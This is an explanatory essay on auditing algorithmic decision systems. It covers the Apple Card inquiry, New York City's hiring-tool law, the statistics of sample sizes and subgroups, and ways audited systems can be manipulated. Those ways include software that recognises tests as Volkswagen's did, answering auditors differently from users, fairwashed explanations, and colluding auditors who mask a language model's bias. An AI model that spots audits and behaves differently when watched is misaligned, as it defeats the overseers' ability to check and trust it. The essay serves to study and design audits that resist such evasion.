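In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur, David Heinemeier Hansson, complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, made the credit decisions. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, treated Heinemeier Hansson and his wife as a matched pair. It called the episode "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit" because the same relevant inputs had produced different outputs.

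The bank replied that it did not know applicants' sex. RAND rightly answered that leaving sex out does not make a model fair, and suggested that testing results by subgroup would probably have caught the bias.

The New York State Department of Financial Services tested the results of Apple Card applications for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), which covers nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch in August 2019 until the complaints. The regulator's statisticians used regression analysis, which estimates how far an outcome differs between groups after allowing for other recorded facts. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The investigators also read several thousand pages of records and interviewed complainants, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of a neutral policy with an unlawfully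 unequal effect.

The couples turned out to be poorly matched for comparison, because spouses who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores. One spouse might be named on the mortgage when the other was not, or have several credit cards when the other had only one. The complaints were a good reason to open an inquiry, but they were weak evidence of sex discrimination without these details about each spouse's credit.

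The regression compares women and men who have the same credit history, so it cannot detect any disadvantage that has already harmed a woman's credit history. The regulator acknowledges that lenders may lawfully use income and past credit, but that these often reflect a long history of discrimination, which a lawful score can perpetuate. The result depends heavily on which factors are held equal, just as it depends on the choice of outcome in the fraud example. The published report also omits the raw approval rates and the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders cannot judge how close "similar" was.

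Another grievance was that the bank had not told customers the reasons for its decisions, although it was able to. When the regulator asked, the bank could name the factors, such as income, debt or missed payments, behind every decision that had prompted a complaint to the regulator. According to RAND, the Hanssons had heard only variations on "it's just the algorithm", and commentators blamed a black box that could not produce an explanation. The law required the bank to explain refusals of credit but not the size of a limit, and the bank had made account holders wait six months before they could appeal.

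The bank raised both women's limits within days of the complaints and dropped the six-month wait. Apple later began to explain on its website how the bank sets credit terms. The regulator could answer the question about groups with the regression, but it needed individual reasons to explain the complainants' own cases, and it could get those only because it had the power to demand them.

### New York City's law on hiring software

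New York City requires output audits of certain hiring tools. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force for employers since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement when employers screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool for bias each year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

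Auditors must calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, auditors normally use records of real candidates. They may pool records from several employers, even if those employers hire for different kinds of job, and may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, they can use test data, for which the department sets no standards.

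An employer's published ratio may therefore depend largely on how the tool treated other companies' applicants. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, since a program that chose applicants at random from a large pool would have an impact ratio close to 1. The law doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement of the law began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody could say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one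 was required. For example, an employer needs an audit if a manager gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion, but another employer using identical software may not need one if it gives the score slightly less weight.

Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a low ratio also had a reason not to publish it, since doing so could lead to a discrimination case far more expensive than the city's fine of at most $1,500 a day for each violation. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

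The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints. In testimony on a later bill, it reported that it had not received many and was taking an "education-first approach". Few candidates would have known enough to complain, though. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. They judged the enforcement "ineffective" and noted that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the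 city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws in his AI strategy, according to an October 2026 newspaper report, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November 2026, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reported that the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Better enforcement should lead to more published audits. However, under the rules as the department explained them in 2023, an employer that published an impact ratio of 0.5 would have met the audit requirement.

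## How much testing is enough, and what can sampling not show?

In the benefit example, the auditor looked at 4,000 claims from each group and found that the score flagged 5% of group A and 7% of group B. A different sample of 8,000 claims would have produced slightly different rates. The agency head needs to know how much of the 2-point gap could be due to chance, and what to decide if the auditor can't tell. Statisticians use a hypothesis test for this, a procedure for choosing between two opposing statements on incomplete evidence.

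### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur show that many audit questions fit the same form. They call the model *f* and write the requirement as a number, *g*(*f*), which is zero or less if the model complies and above zero if it does not. For the gap in flag rates,

*g*(*f*) = |rate for A − rate for B| − *η*

where *η* is the tolerance, the largest gap the agency will accept. These are the rates the model would produce across everyone who might claim, so nobody can observe *g*(*f*) directly, and the auditor has to judge from a sample whether it is above zero. Other requirements need only a different *g*. If the agency wants no score to be wrong by more than 20 points, *g* is the largest error on any claim, minus 20.

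The auditor's evidence is the 8,000 claims and their scores. A decision rule, which the auditor should choose beforehand, turns this evidence into a verdict. Any rule will sometimes give the wrong verdict, so somebody has to decide how often the audit may fail a compliant model. A common limit is 5%. Among the rules that stay within this limit, the best one catches the most noncompliant models.

The auditor also has to assume something about where the evidence came from, usually that the claims were drawn at random and are independent of each other. If the vendor picked the claims, or if one landlord filled in 300 of the forms for his tenants, the result is less certain than calculated.

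An earlier draft by Cen and Alur, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, suggests that policymakers would not need to understand every system, because they could specify the parameters of the test instead. That would save a lot of work, but most of the disagreement about a system would then be about the parameters, since an agency head who sets *η* at 2.5 points rather than 1 has made a decision about discrimination.

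### The burden of proof

A hypothesis test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, which the auditor abandons only if the evidence against it is strong. The auditor can presume either that the system complies or that it doesn't.

To run either test, the auditor needs the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to the next:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 4,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0053

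The standard error is 0.53 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the measured gap of 2.0 points gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.0 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap for about 95 of every 100 samples. A one-sided test uses 1.645 standard errors, which gives a lower bound of 1.1 points or an upper bound of 2.9.

With the original tolerance of one point, the system fails under both presumptions because even the lower bound is above one point. Suppose the agency head had instead chosen a tolerance of 2.5 points.

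| The auditor presumes | To overturn this, the evidence must show | One-sided 95% bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | a gap above 2.5 points | at least 1.1 | Pass |
| Non-compliance | a gap below 2.5 points | at most 2.9 | Fail |

The claims, the flags and the tolerance are the same in both rows. The evidence is too weak to show which side of 2.5 the true gap is on, so the outcome depends on the presumption.

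Cen and Alur liken this to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of presumption also affects how much a vendor has reason to disclose. In the earlier example with a one-point tolerance, if the vendor hands over only 400 claims from each group, with the same flag rates, the standard error rises to 1.7 points and the lower bound drops below zero. If the auditor presumes compliance, a system that failed on 4,000 claims per group passes on 400, so a vendor that expects a bad result has reason to release as little as it can. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, withholding claims only makes failure more likely.

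Cen and Alur point out that New York City's hiring law does not specify the period an employer's records must cover, and that the city's rules ask for enough data to be "statistically significant" without naming the null hypothesis. A significant result can only reject the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and the tool is in fact fair, more data will not produce a significant result confirming compliance. An employer told to keep adding records until the audit becomes significant might never finish.

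The right presumption depends on what follows from the verdict. A court that is about to fine a company has good reason to presume compliance. The agency head is only deciding whether to sign, and the vendor has the data, so she should presume non-compliance. But with 4,000 claims per group and a one-point tolerance, even a score that flagged exactly 5% of both groups would then pass only about one time in three. She can reasonably make the vendor prove compliance only if the vendor can get enough claims to do so.

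In either case she should ask for the interval as well as the verdict, because a pass under a presumption of compliance means only that the auditor could not prove a breach. If the tolerance were 2.5 points and the true gap were 3.0, an audit of this size would detect the breach less than a quarter of the time.

### How many claims would settle it

Under a presumption of non-compliance, the system passes once 1.645 standard errors come to less than the 0.5 points between the observed gap and the tolerance. If the observed rates held, that would take about 12,200 claims per group:

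*n* = (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) × (1.645 / 0.005)² ≈ 12,200

But even if the true rates are 5% and 7%, the gap in a new sample has about an even chance of coming out above 2.0 percentage points, and then the system would fail again. For an 80% chance of passing, the vendor needs about 27,800 claims per group. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the auditor had 40,000 claims from group A and 400 from group B, the standard error would be 1.3 points, more than twice what it was with 4,000 from each, even though the total is five times as large. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures an audit's data requirement as the minimum number of samples needed from each group.

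Repeated audits need more data too. The vendor replaces its model every quarter, so it will release 20 versions in five years. If every version barely complied and each audit had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. If the agency instead presumed that a model was noncompliant until an audit showed otherwise, a vendor whose model was just over the limit could request 20 audits and have the same 64% chance of passing at least one. The agency can count every attempt and set a stricter standard for each audit, but each audit would then need a larger sample of claims.

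### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose the agency head has heard that the score sometimes jumps to 100 when a file gives only a year of birth, as the files of some refugees do. The auditor tests *n* randomly chosen claims and finds no such failure. If failures occur at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which

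(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 100, or 2,000 of the agency's claims a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or 20 claims a year, the auditor needs 29,956 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 47,400.

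The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

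Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but that record was still consistent with a death rate of up to about 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the rate for human drivers. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to assess the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock also note that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are.

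Their calculation treats each car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, a researcher objects that engineers have reasons to trust a car before it reaches the road, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose engineers think a system has a 10% chance of having a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses on average, and a 90% chance of having no fault. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a fault falls to about 4%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall to about 27%. The objection seems right to me in principle, but it helps an official only if she can check the engineers' initial confidence, and she cannot do that by looking at outputs. The researcher also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

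### The worst case

A rate below 1 in 10,000 can still be above zero. If the agency promises that the score will never be wrong by more than 20 points, even the claim with the largest error must meet that limit, and a random sample is unlikely to include that claim. The auditor could be sure only by testing every possible claim. A form with just 40 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand a second. If the form also has a free-text box, the number of possible claims is practically unlimited. Testing them all would also give the auditor a complete copy of the model's behaviour, which is why Cen and Alur suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate.

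Rare failures may also become common once people know about them. Suppose one odd combination of answers always produces a score of 2. Honest claimants might give it once in a million claims, so the auditor would almost certainly miss it. A fraudster who found it would use it in every claim and perhaps sell it to others.

### Groups within groups

A score can flag men and women at the same rate, and two nationalities at the same rate, and still flag some combinations of sex and nationality more often than others. Suppose it flags 4% of men and 8% of women of nationality A, but 8% of men and 4% of women of nationality B. If the four subgroups are the same size, the rate is 6% for each sex and each nationality, so an auditor who checked only those rates would find no gap.

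Checking the combinations takes far more data. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands, disability and ten regions make 1,200 subgroups. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, leaving most subgroups with few cases. The auditor's 8,000 claims would provide an average of fewer than seven per subgroup. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the score flags 7% of a subgroup's claims but 5% of everyone else's, the auditor needs about 1,300 claims from that subgroup. Testing all 1,200 subgroups this way would require over seven years of claims, even if the subgroups were equally large. And if the auditor tested each at the usual 5% false-positive rate, about 60 would look suspicious by chance.

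*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit as the point at which statistical uncertainty is larger than the gap being measured. The smaller the subgroup, the larger a gap must be to be distinguishable from noise. The paper proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, which for group B would be about 1.0 of the 2.0 points. This discourages developers from correcting differences that are only noise. But it also presumes compliance for every small subgroup, since a real gap that affects only a few people may count as zero.

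Other work from 2026 asks whether a cleverer method could manage with much less data. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider an auditor who submits one person from each of *k* groups at a time and learns only how the outputs differ. The auditor wants to know where the model treats the groups differently, as well as by how much, and will accept a wrong answer for a share *ε* of such comparisons. If the auditor must also succeed with high probability, any method needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of at least the order of

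max{*DS*<sub>*k*</sub>, min(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>, 1/*ε*)}

The number *s*<sub>*k*</sub> counts the places where a difference in treatment could exist without showing up anywhere else. If there are 500 of them, the auditor has to check all 500 or accept more errors. *DS*<sub>*k*</sub> measures how varied the possible patterns of treatment are. Just estimating the gaps by sampling each group takes on the order of *k*/*ε*² queries, where *ε* is now the margin of error, so doubling the number of groups roughly doubles the number of queries. These results leave out constant factors, so the agency head can't use them to set a sample size, but they give her a reason to doubt a consultant who promises to find all of a complicated model's biases with a few hundred queries.

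Vendors also need enough data to calibrate their scores. A score is calibrated if, among claims to which it gives a 30% chance of fraud, 30% are fraudulent. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that building a predictor calibrated within each of many groups takes about 1/*ε*³ examples, where *ε* is the permitted error, compared with about 1/*ε*² for calibration overall. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as much data, rather than 100 times. The higher figure applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks; for a fixed number of groups, the requirement remains about 1/*ε*². The proof covers building a predictor, and checking a finished one may be easier, but a vendor that claims calibration for hundreds of subgroups should be able to say how much data it had.

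### Different people and later versions

A sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Suppose the score wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants with steady jobs and 10% of honest seasonal workers. It would then wrongly flag about 1.5% of honest claimants in a city where 5% of them are seasonal workers, and 4.6% in a farming district where 40% are. An auditor can recalculate the figure for any mix of the two groups, but only if the sample included both.

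Even within the right population, an average can hide how a small group is treated. Ajarra and Basu note that differences in treatment among very rare cases contribute little to the measured gap. If the score flagged every claimant in a community that makes up one in a thousand of group B, group B's flag rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points.

When the vendor replaces the model, the auditor has to test again. The agency receives about 50,000 claims a quarter, so collecting the 29,956 clean tests from new claims alone would take more than half of the version's life. The auditor can save time by running stored claims through each new version. The agency could then repeat the test of the gap on each version and ask the vendor to explain any large changes in individual scores. This would be better than requiring the answers to stay the same, which would block corrections. Ajarra and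 Basu also point out that requiring agreement on a large set of test cases restricts an update much more than requiring the same gap between groups.

The claimants can also change while the model stays the same, which engineers call drift. If a factory closes and half a town moves to irregular work, January's test results may no longer hold for the people who apply in June.

### Searching, monitoring and narrower use

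An auditor can choose test cases deliberately instead of at random. Cen and Alur expect an audit to catch more breaches, at the same rate of false alarms, if the auditor bases each query on the previous results. For the fraud score, the auditor might take claims that scored just under 80 and change one answer at a time to see which changes push them over. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, the RAND report's suggestions for cars include simulators and scenario tests, which would let testers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses mathematical optimisation to search for the subgroup that a model treats least fairly.

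A targeted search can find failures that random tests would probably miss, and a single failure disproves an assurance that something never happens. But a targeted search can't show how often failures happen. If 12 of 200 hand-picked claims go wrong, the auditor cannot conclude that 6% of real claims do. The worst gap among 1,200 subgroups is also likely to be partly due to chance, so the auditor should check it on fresh claims. If a search finds no failures, how reassuring that is depends on the searcher's skill, even if the vendor answers every query honestly.

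Monitoring provides evidence about the current version and the people who actually apply. Suppose an update raises group B's flag rate from 7% to 9%, and group B makes a tenth of all claims. With one month's claims, the agency would detect the rise about nine times in ten. For the same rise in a subgroup that makes 1% of claims, the chance is about one in four after a month and about even after three months, when the vendor replaces the model again. By then the agency has already investigated the extra people flagged. It also needs the random checks of unflagged claims to learn whether accuracy has changed, because it can't tell from flag rates alone. Kalra and Paddock nonetheless want regulations that can change as evidence about self-driving cars accumulates, since no method of testing will remove all the uncertainty.

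The agency can also narrow the conditions of use. It might apply the score only to claimants with one employer and complete records, and send everyone else's claims to staff. The auditor then has a smaller range of inputs to cover, and the sample is more likely to resemble the people the model scores. Kalra and Paddock's method works for cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions, as long as they are compared with human drivers in those conditions. That comparison can require more testing. If people have half as many fatal crashes per mile on the permitted roads as on roads overall, the cars need twice as many miles without a fatal crash to show that they are as safe. The agency's software should enforce the restriction by sending any claim outside the limits to staff before it reaches the model.

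Limiting what a flag can trigger may help more than limiting whom the score covers. If a flag stops the rent money, the agency head may be unwilling to accept the year-of-birth failure more than once in 10,000 claims. If a flag only prompts an investigator to read the file while payment continues, the agency head might accept the failure once in 100 claims, and the auditor would need 299 clean tests instead of 29,956.

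## Can a system pass an audit and behave differently in use?

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software could tell an emissions test from ordinary driving. During an official test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software checked the position of the wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, it ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it weakened them, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

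The laboratories had measured correctly. Testing ten times as many cars would have given them a more precise figure for emissions on rollers, but no information about emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. An auditor of the fraud score could have the same problem. The sample sizes worked out so far all assume that the vendor's system scores the auditor's claims the same way it scores everyone else's.

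### Four kinds of audit manipulation

Audit manipulation is anything the audited party does that makes a system look better in the audit than it is in use. The vendor of the fraud score could manipulate the records, the answers, the model or the explanation.

If the auditor asks for 4,000 claims from each group, the vendor can choose which ones to send. The score flags 5% of group A's claims and 7% of group B's, but the vendor could hide the difference by sending 200 flagged claims and 3,800 unflagged ones from group B, which is also 5%. Every record would be genuine. The agency can prevent this by drawing the sample from its own files.

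The vendor could also give auditors different answers than it gives users. In the sample of 4,000 claims from each group, the gap was 2 points and the tolerance was 1 point. The vendor could bring the measured gap down to the tolerance by removing 40 of group B's 280 flags, or 0.5% of all answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of changes needed is at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If the sample contained only 400 claims from group B, the vendor could pass by changing four answers.

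Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search Meta's public ad library for scams, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

A vendor can answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. Because the fraud score is updated quarterly, such a change would be easy to make and hard to distinguish from routine maintenance. A vendor can also change the model without intending to deceive. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

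Finally, the vendor can choose an explanation that looks fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Suppose it builds a simple model that imitates the score without using anything related to nationality, and reports that the two agree on 95% of claims. This is weak support for the explanation, because the score flags only 5% of claims, so a rule that flagged nobody would agree with it just as often. An official who asks for an explanation instead of an audit therefore has to check the explanation too.

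### What a manipulation-proof estimate guarantees

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, deal with the company that changes its model after the audit. They assume that it must keep giving the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again, but that it can change any other answer. They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it would stay accurate whichever model the company switched to under that rule:

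max |*μ*(*h*) − *μ̂*| ≤ *ε*, over every model *h* in the class *H* that agrees with the audited model on *S*

Here *S* is the set of questions, *μ*(*h*) is the true rate gap of model *h*, *μ̂* is the auditor's estimate, and *ε* is the permitted error. The class *H* contains all the models the company might use, such as every decision tree of a certain size.

An ordinary random sample can give an accurate estimate that is not manipulation-proof. Suppose group B could submit only 8,000 different claims, all equally common. The auditor tests a random 4,000 and finds 280 flags, so the flag rate is close to 7%. If the vendor can use any model, it can keep those 4,000 answers and flag all of the other claims or none of them. The true rate could then be anywhere from 3.5% to 53.5%.

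The auditor can do much better if the class is small. Suppose the auditor knows that the system flags everyone whose tenancy is shorter than some number of days, from 1 to 1,024, and uses no other information. Each well-chosen question halves the number of possible cut-offs, so the auditor can find the right one with ten questions. Only that cut-off fits all ten answers, so the vendor cannot change it without contradicting one of them.

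Yan and Zhang's general method works in a similar way. The auditor tracks every model in the class that fits the answers so far, then asks the question that would leave the fewest further questions if the less helpful answer came back. When the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models differ by no more than 2*ε*, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case. Finding the best question usually takes far too much computing, though, so Yan and Zhang also offer a faster method that needs somewhat more questions.

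The guarantee requires the vendor to tell the truth about what class of model it uses, which the auditor can't confirm from outputs. It also requires the vendor to keep to its earlier answers. The auditor can enforce this only by repeating its queries in a way that the vendor can't distinguish from ordinary use, because a vendor that recognizes a test can pass it again, as Volkswagen would have in the same laboratory.

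### Large models leave the most room

Modern models are often flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the company can use a model that gives any combination of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling as a protection against later changes. They measure the remaining room for manipulation as the difference between the largest and smallest gaps that still fit the audit:

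room = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The gap can run from −1, where the system flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other, to +1, where it does the reverse. Before the audit, the gap therefore has room to vary by 2, or 200 percentage points. If the agency's 200,000 annual claims came equally from the two groups, an auditor who tested 4,000 from each would have tested 4% of each group's claims. The gap would still have room to vary by 1.92, or 192 points.

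The formula contains only the number of claims tested, because for such a model you can't use the answer on one claim to predict the answer on another, so choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help. The random sample still measures the audited model's gap to within about a point, but the agency learns almost nothing from it about what the vendor could install the next day without contradicting the audit.

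An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model a vendor uses has to assume that any combination of answers is possible. A vendor that keeps its model type secret therefore puts the auditor in the worst position, even if the model is quite simple.

No real model can fit every conceivable set of answers, so Godinot and colleagues also consider models that can fit any audit sample of reasonable size and still predict well elsewhere. Many large models come close to this. Godinot and colleagues prove that a model of this kind keeps at least a certain amount of room to behave differently in use, and that this minimum is the same however the auditor chooses the questions. They conclude that auditors cannot do better than random sampling on the large models now in use. The proof does not quite establish this, because well-chosen questions might leave less room than random ones.

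They then tested 500 settings of four kinds of model on records of students, criminal defendants and census respondents, auditing a random tenth of each dataset. More flexible models left more room for different behavior outside the audit. On the census data, linear models left very little, while the most flexible models came close to the full 200 points. The effect was smaller on the defendant data. The experiments did not include language models or other very large neural networks, so the conclusion for those rests on the theory.

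Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse a company could make the gap if it wanted to. To widen the gap in the fraud score, the vendor would flag group B's unflagged claims and remove group A's flags. Write *N* for the number of claims it could change in this way, *B* for the number the auditor can test, and *s* for the size of the larger group. Even if the auditor picks the best possible claims to test, the vendor can still increase the gap by at least

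(*N* − *B*) / *s*

With 100,000 claims from each group, *N* is 93,000 + 5,000 = 98,000. After an audit of 8,000 claims, an increase of 90 points is still possible. To limit the increase to one point, the auditor would have to test exactly the right 97,000 of the year's 200,000 claims. If the sample must also contain equal numbers from each group and show a gap within one point of the true one, the possible increase after an audit of 8,000 is about 94 points, because the auditor has to use some tests on claims that the vendor has no reason to change.

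The calculation covers only what the audit answers rule out, but the agency also sees its live flag rates. It would notice an increase of 90 points, because the score would be flagging almost everyone in group B. An increase from 2 points to 4 would fit the audit answers equally well, but the agency might need weeks of claims to detect it.

Companies also had less freedom with real models than the formula allows. In Verma and colleagues' experiments on the COMPAS data, a company using logistic regression, a simple standard method, had very little freedom left once the auditor had tested more than about 50 people. This gives an agency another reason to prefer a simple model when one performs well enough, provided that someone can inspect the system and confirm that it is simple. For a large model, the agency needs some other assurance that the vendor has not changed it, such as a cryptographic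 commitment.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

If the vendor doesn't know which answers the auditor will count, it can't correct just those. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues sets out an audit based on this idea:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, perhaps 80,000 benefit claims.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a code that would reveal any later change.
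3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample, perhaps 8,000, and looks up those answers by private information retrieval. In this technique the auditor sends an encrypted request, and the provider's computer processes it without decrypting it. The provider never learns which answers the auditor retrieved.
4. The auditor calculates the gap as usual.

The provider has to score ten times as many claims as in an ordinary audit and run the retrieval software, but it does not have to change its model or reveal more answers. Each lookup in a one-gibibyte database took about an eighth of a second.

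The vendor of the fraud score would now have to change 400 answers instead of 40 to bring the gap across the whole set down to one point. The auditor can look for such changes by including some cases for which the system's real answers are already known, for example because someone obtained them earlier as an ordinary user. The larger the share of answers the vendor changes, the more likely it is to change one of these.

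Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance that an auditor with 50 known answers would catch a provider that hides half of its gap and recognises only 20% of those answers.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS), by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

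The improvement depends on the researchers' assumption that the provider wants an 80% chance of passing the hidden audit. In the ordinary audit, the provider removes half of the gap, which is just enough to pass. In the hidden audit, it can't be sure what gap the secret sample will show, so under the researchers' formula it removes the entire gap, which means changing about twice the share of answers. But the formula gives a number of changes that would be enough, and fewer might also work. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of passing could remove half of the gap, and the auditor would catch it with the known answers no more often than in the ordinary audit.

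Hiding the sample still helps, because that provider would fail about half the time, whereas it would be sure to pass an ordinary audit. The method does not show how the system treats cases outside the agreed set, so a provider could give fair answers on all 80,000 claims and different ones to the public.

The benefit example allows a simpler check because the agency itself uses the system. It already has the live scores for last month's claims, which the vendor supplied before anyone had chosen a sample. The auditor can calculate the gap from those scores, or resubmit some of the same claims during the audit and compare the two sets of scores. If they differ and the vendor has not updated the model in between, the vendor needs to explain the difference. A regulator auditing a bank would first need the bank's records or ordinary customers willing to help.

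### Scoring rules that resist gaming

A company that answers truthfully may still be able to improve its audit result by changing what the auditor counts. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this for recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. Suppose a regulator uses a classifier to score each item's harmfulness from 0 to 1 and caps the average score of a platform's recommendations at 0.20. The same harmful post exists in two wordings, which the classifier scores 0.95 and 0.15. A platform that recommended only the second wording would pass, even though everything it showed was harmful.

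Burnat and Davidson's solution is to publish groups of items that mean the same thing and give every item the highest score in its group. Both wordings then count as 0.95, and the platform gains nothing by choosing between them. Among rules that score all equivalent items alike and never lower an item's score, this one raises the scores least. It also gives the regulator a limit on harm:

harmful share ≤ (average score / *α*) + *η*

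Each harmful group has a top score, and *α* is the lowest of these top scores, while *η* allows for errors in the groups and their labels. If *α* is 0.85 and there are no errors, at most 23.5% of the material recommended by a platform that meets the limit of 0.20 can be harmful. If the classifier gives every wording of one kind of harm a score close to zero, the limit becomes useless.

Burnat and Davidson tested the rule on 500 invented catalogues of content, in which the platform chose whatever was most profitable within the limit. With the ordinary scores, all of the platform's recommendations were harmful. With the new rule, an average of 11.6% were harmful, compared with 26.6% when the average score in each group was used instead of the highest. The 100% figure shows how badly a scoring rule can fail, but it can't be used to estimate harm on real platforms, because the researchers gave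 every harmful item a low-scoring twin that was slightly more profitable.

The rule leaves most of the work to the regulator, who must decide which items are equivalent and publish the groups before the platform acts. The platform must report truthfully what it recommended and must not be allowed to invent wordings outside the published groups. Even if reviewers group 98% of items correctly, the platform can direct all its traffic to the other 2%, so the average rate of agreement between reviewers is not a safe value for *η*.

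A benefit agency could use the same idea on a smaller scale. If the audit counted only flags, the vendor could reduce group B's flag rate by sending some claims to investigators as "document checks" instead. The agency head can prevent this by defining a flag beforehand as any label that delays a payment.

### When an auditor colludes

All these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit that several organisations share because none has enough cases of its own. Hospitals or employers, for instance, might each put their own cases to a language model and exchange only counts, since the cases are confidential. If one of them secretly works for the model's provider, it can make up its counts, and the others cannot check them.

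In one example, 20 honest auditors tested whether a language model labelled online comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at similar rates. It labelled comments about Muslims as toxic more often, by 23 points. Two colluding auditors submitted invented counts that brought the combined estimate of the gap within the 5-point tolerance.

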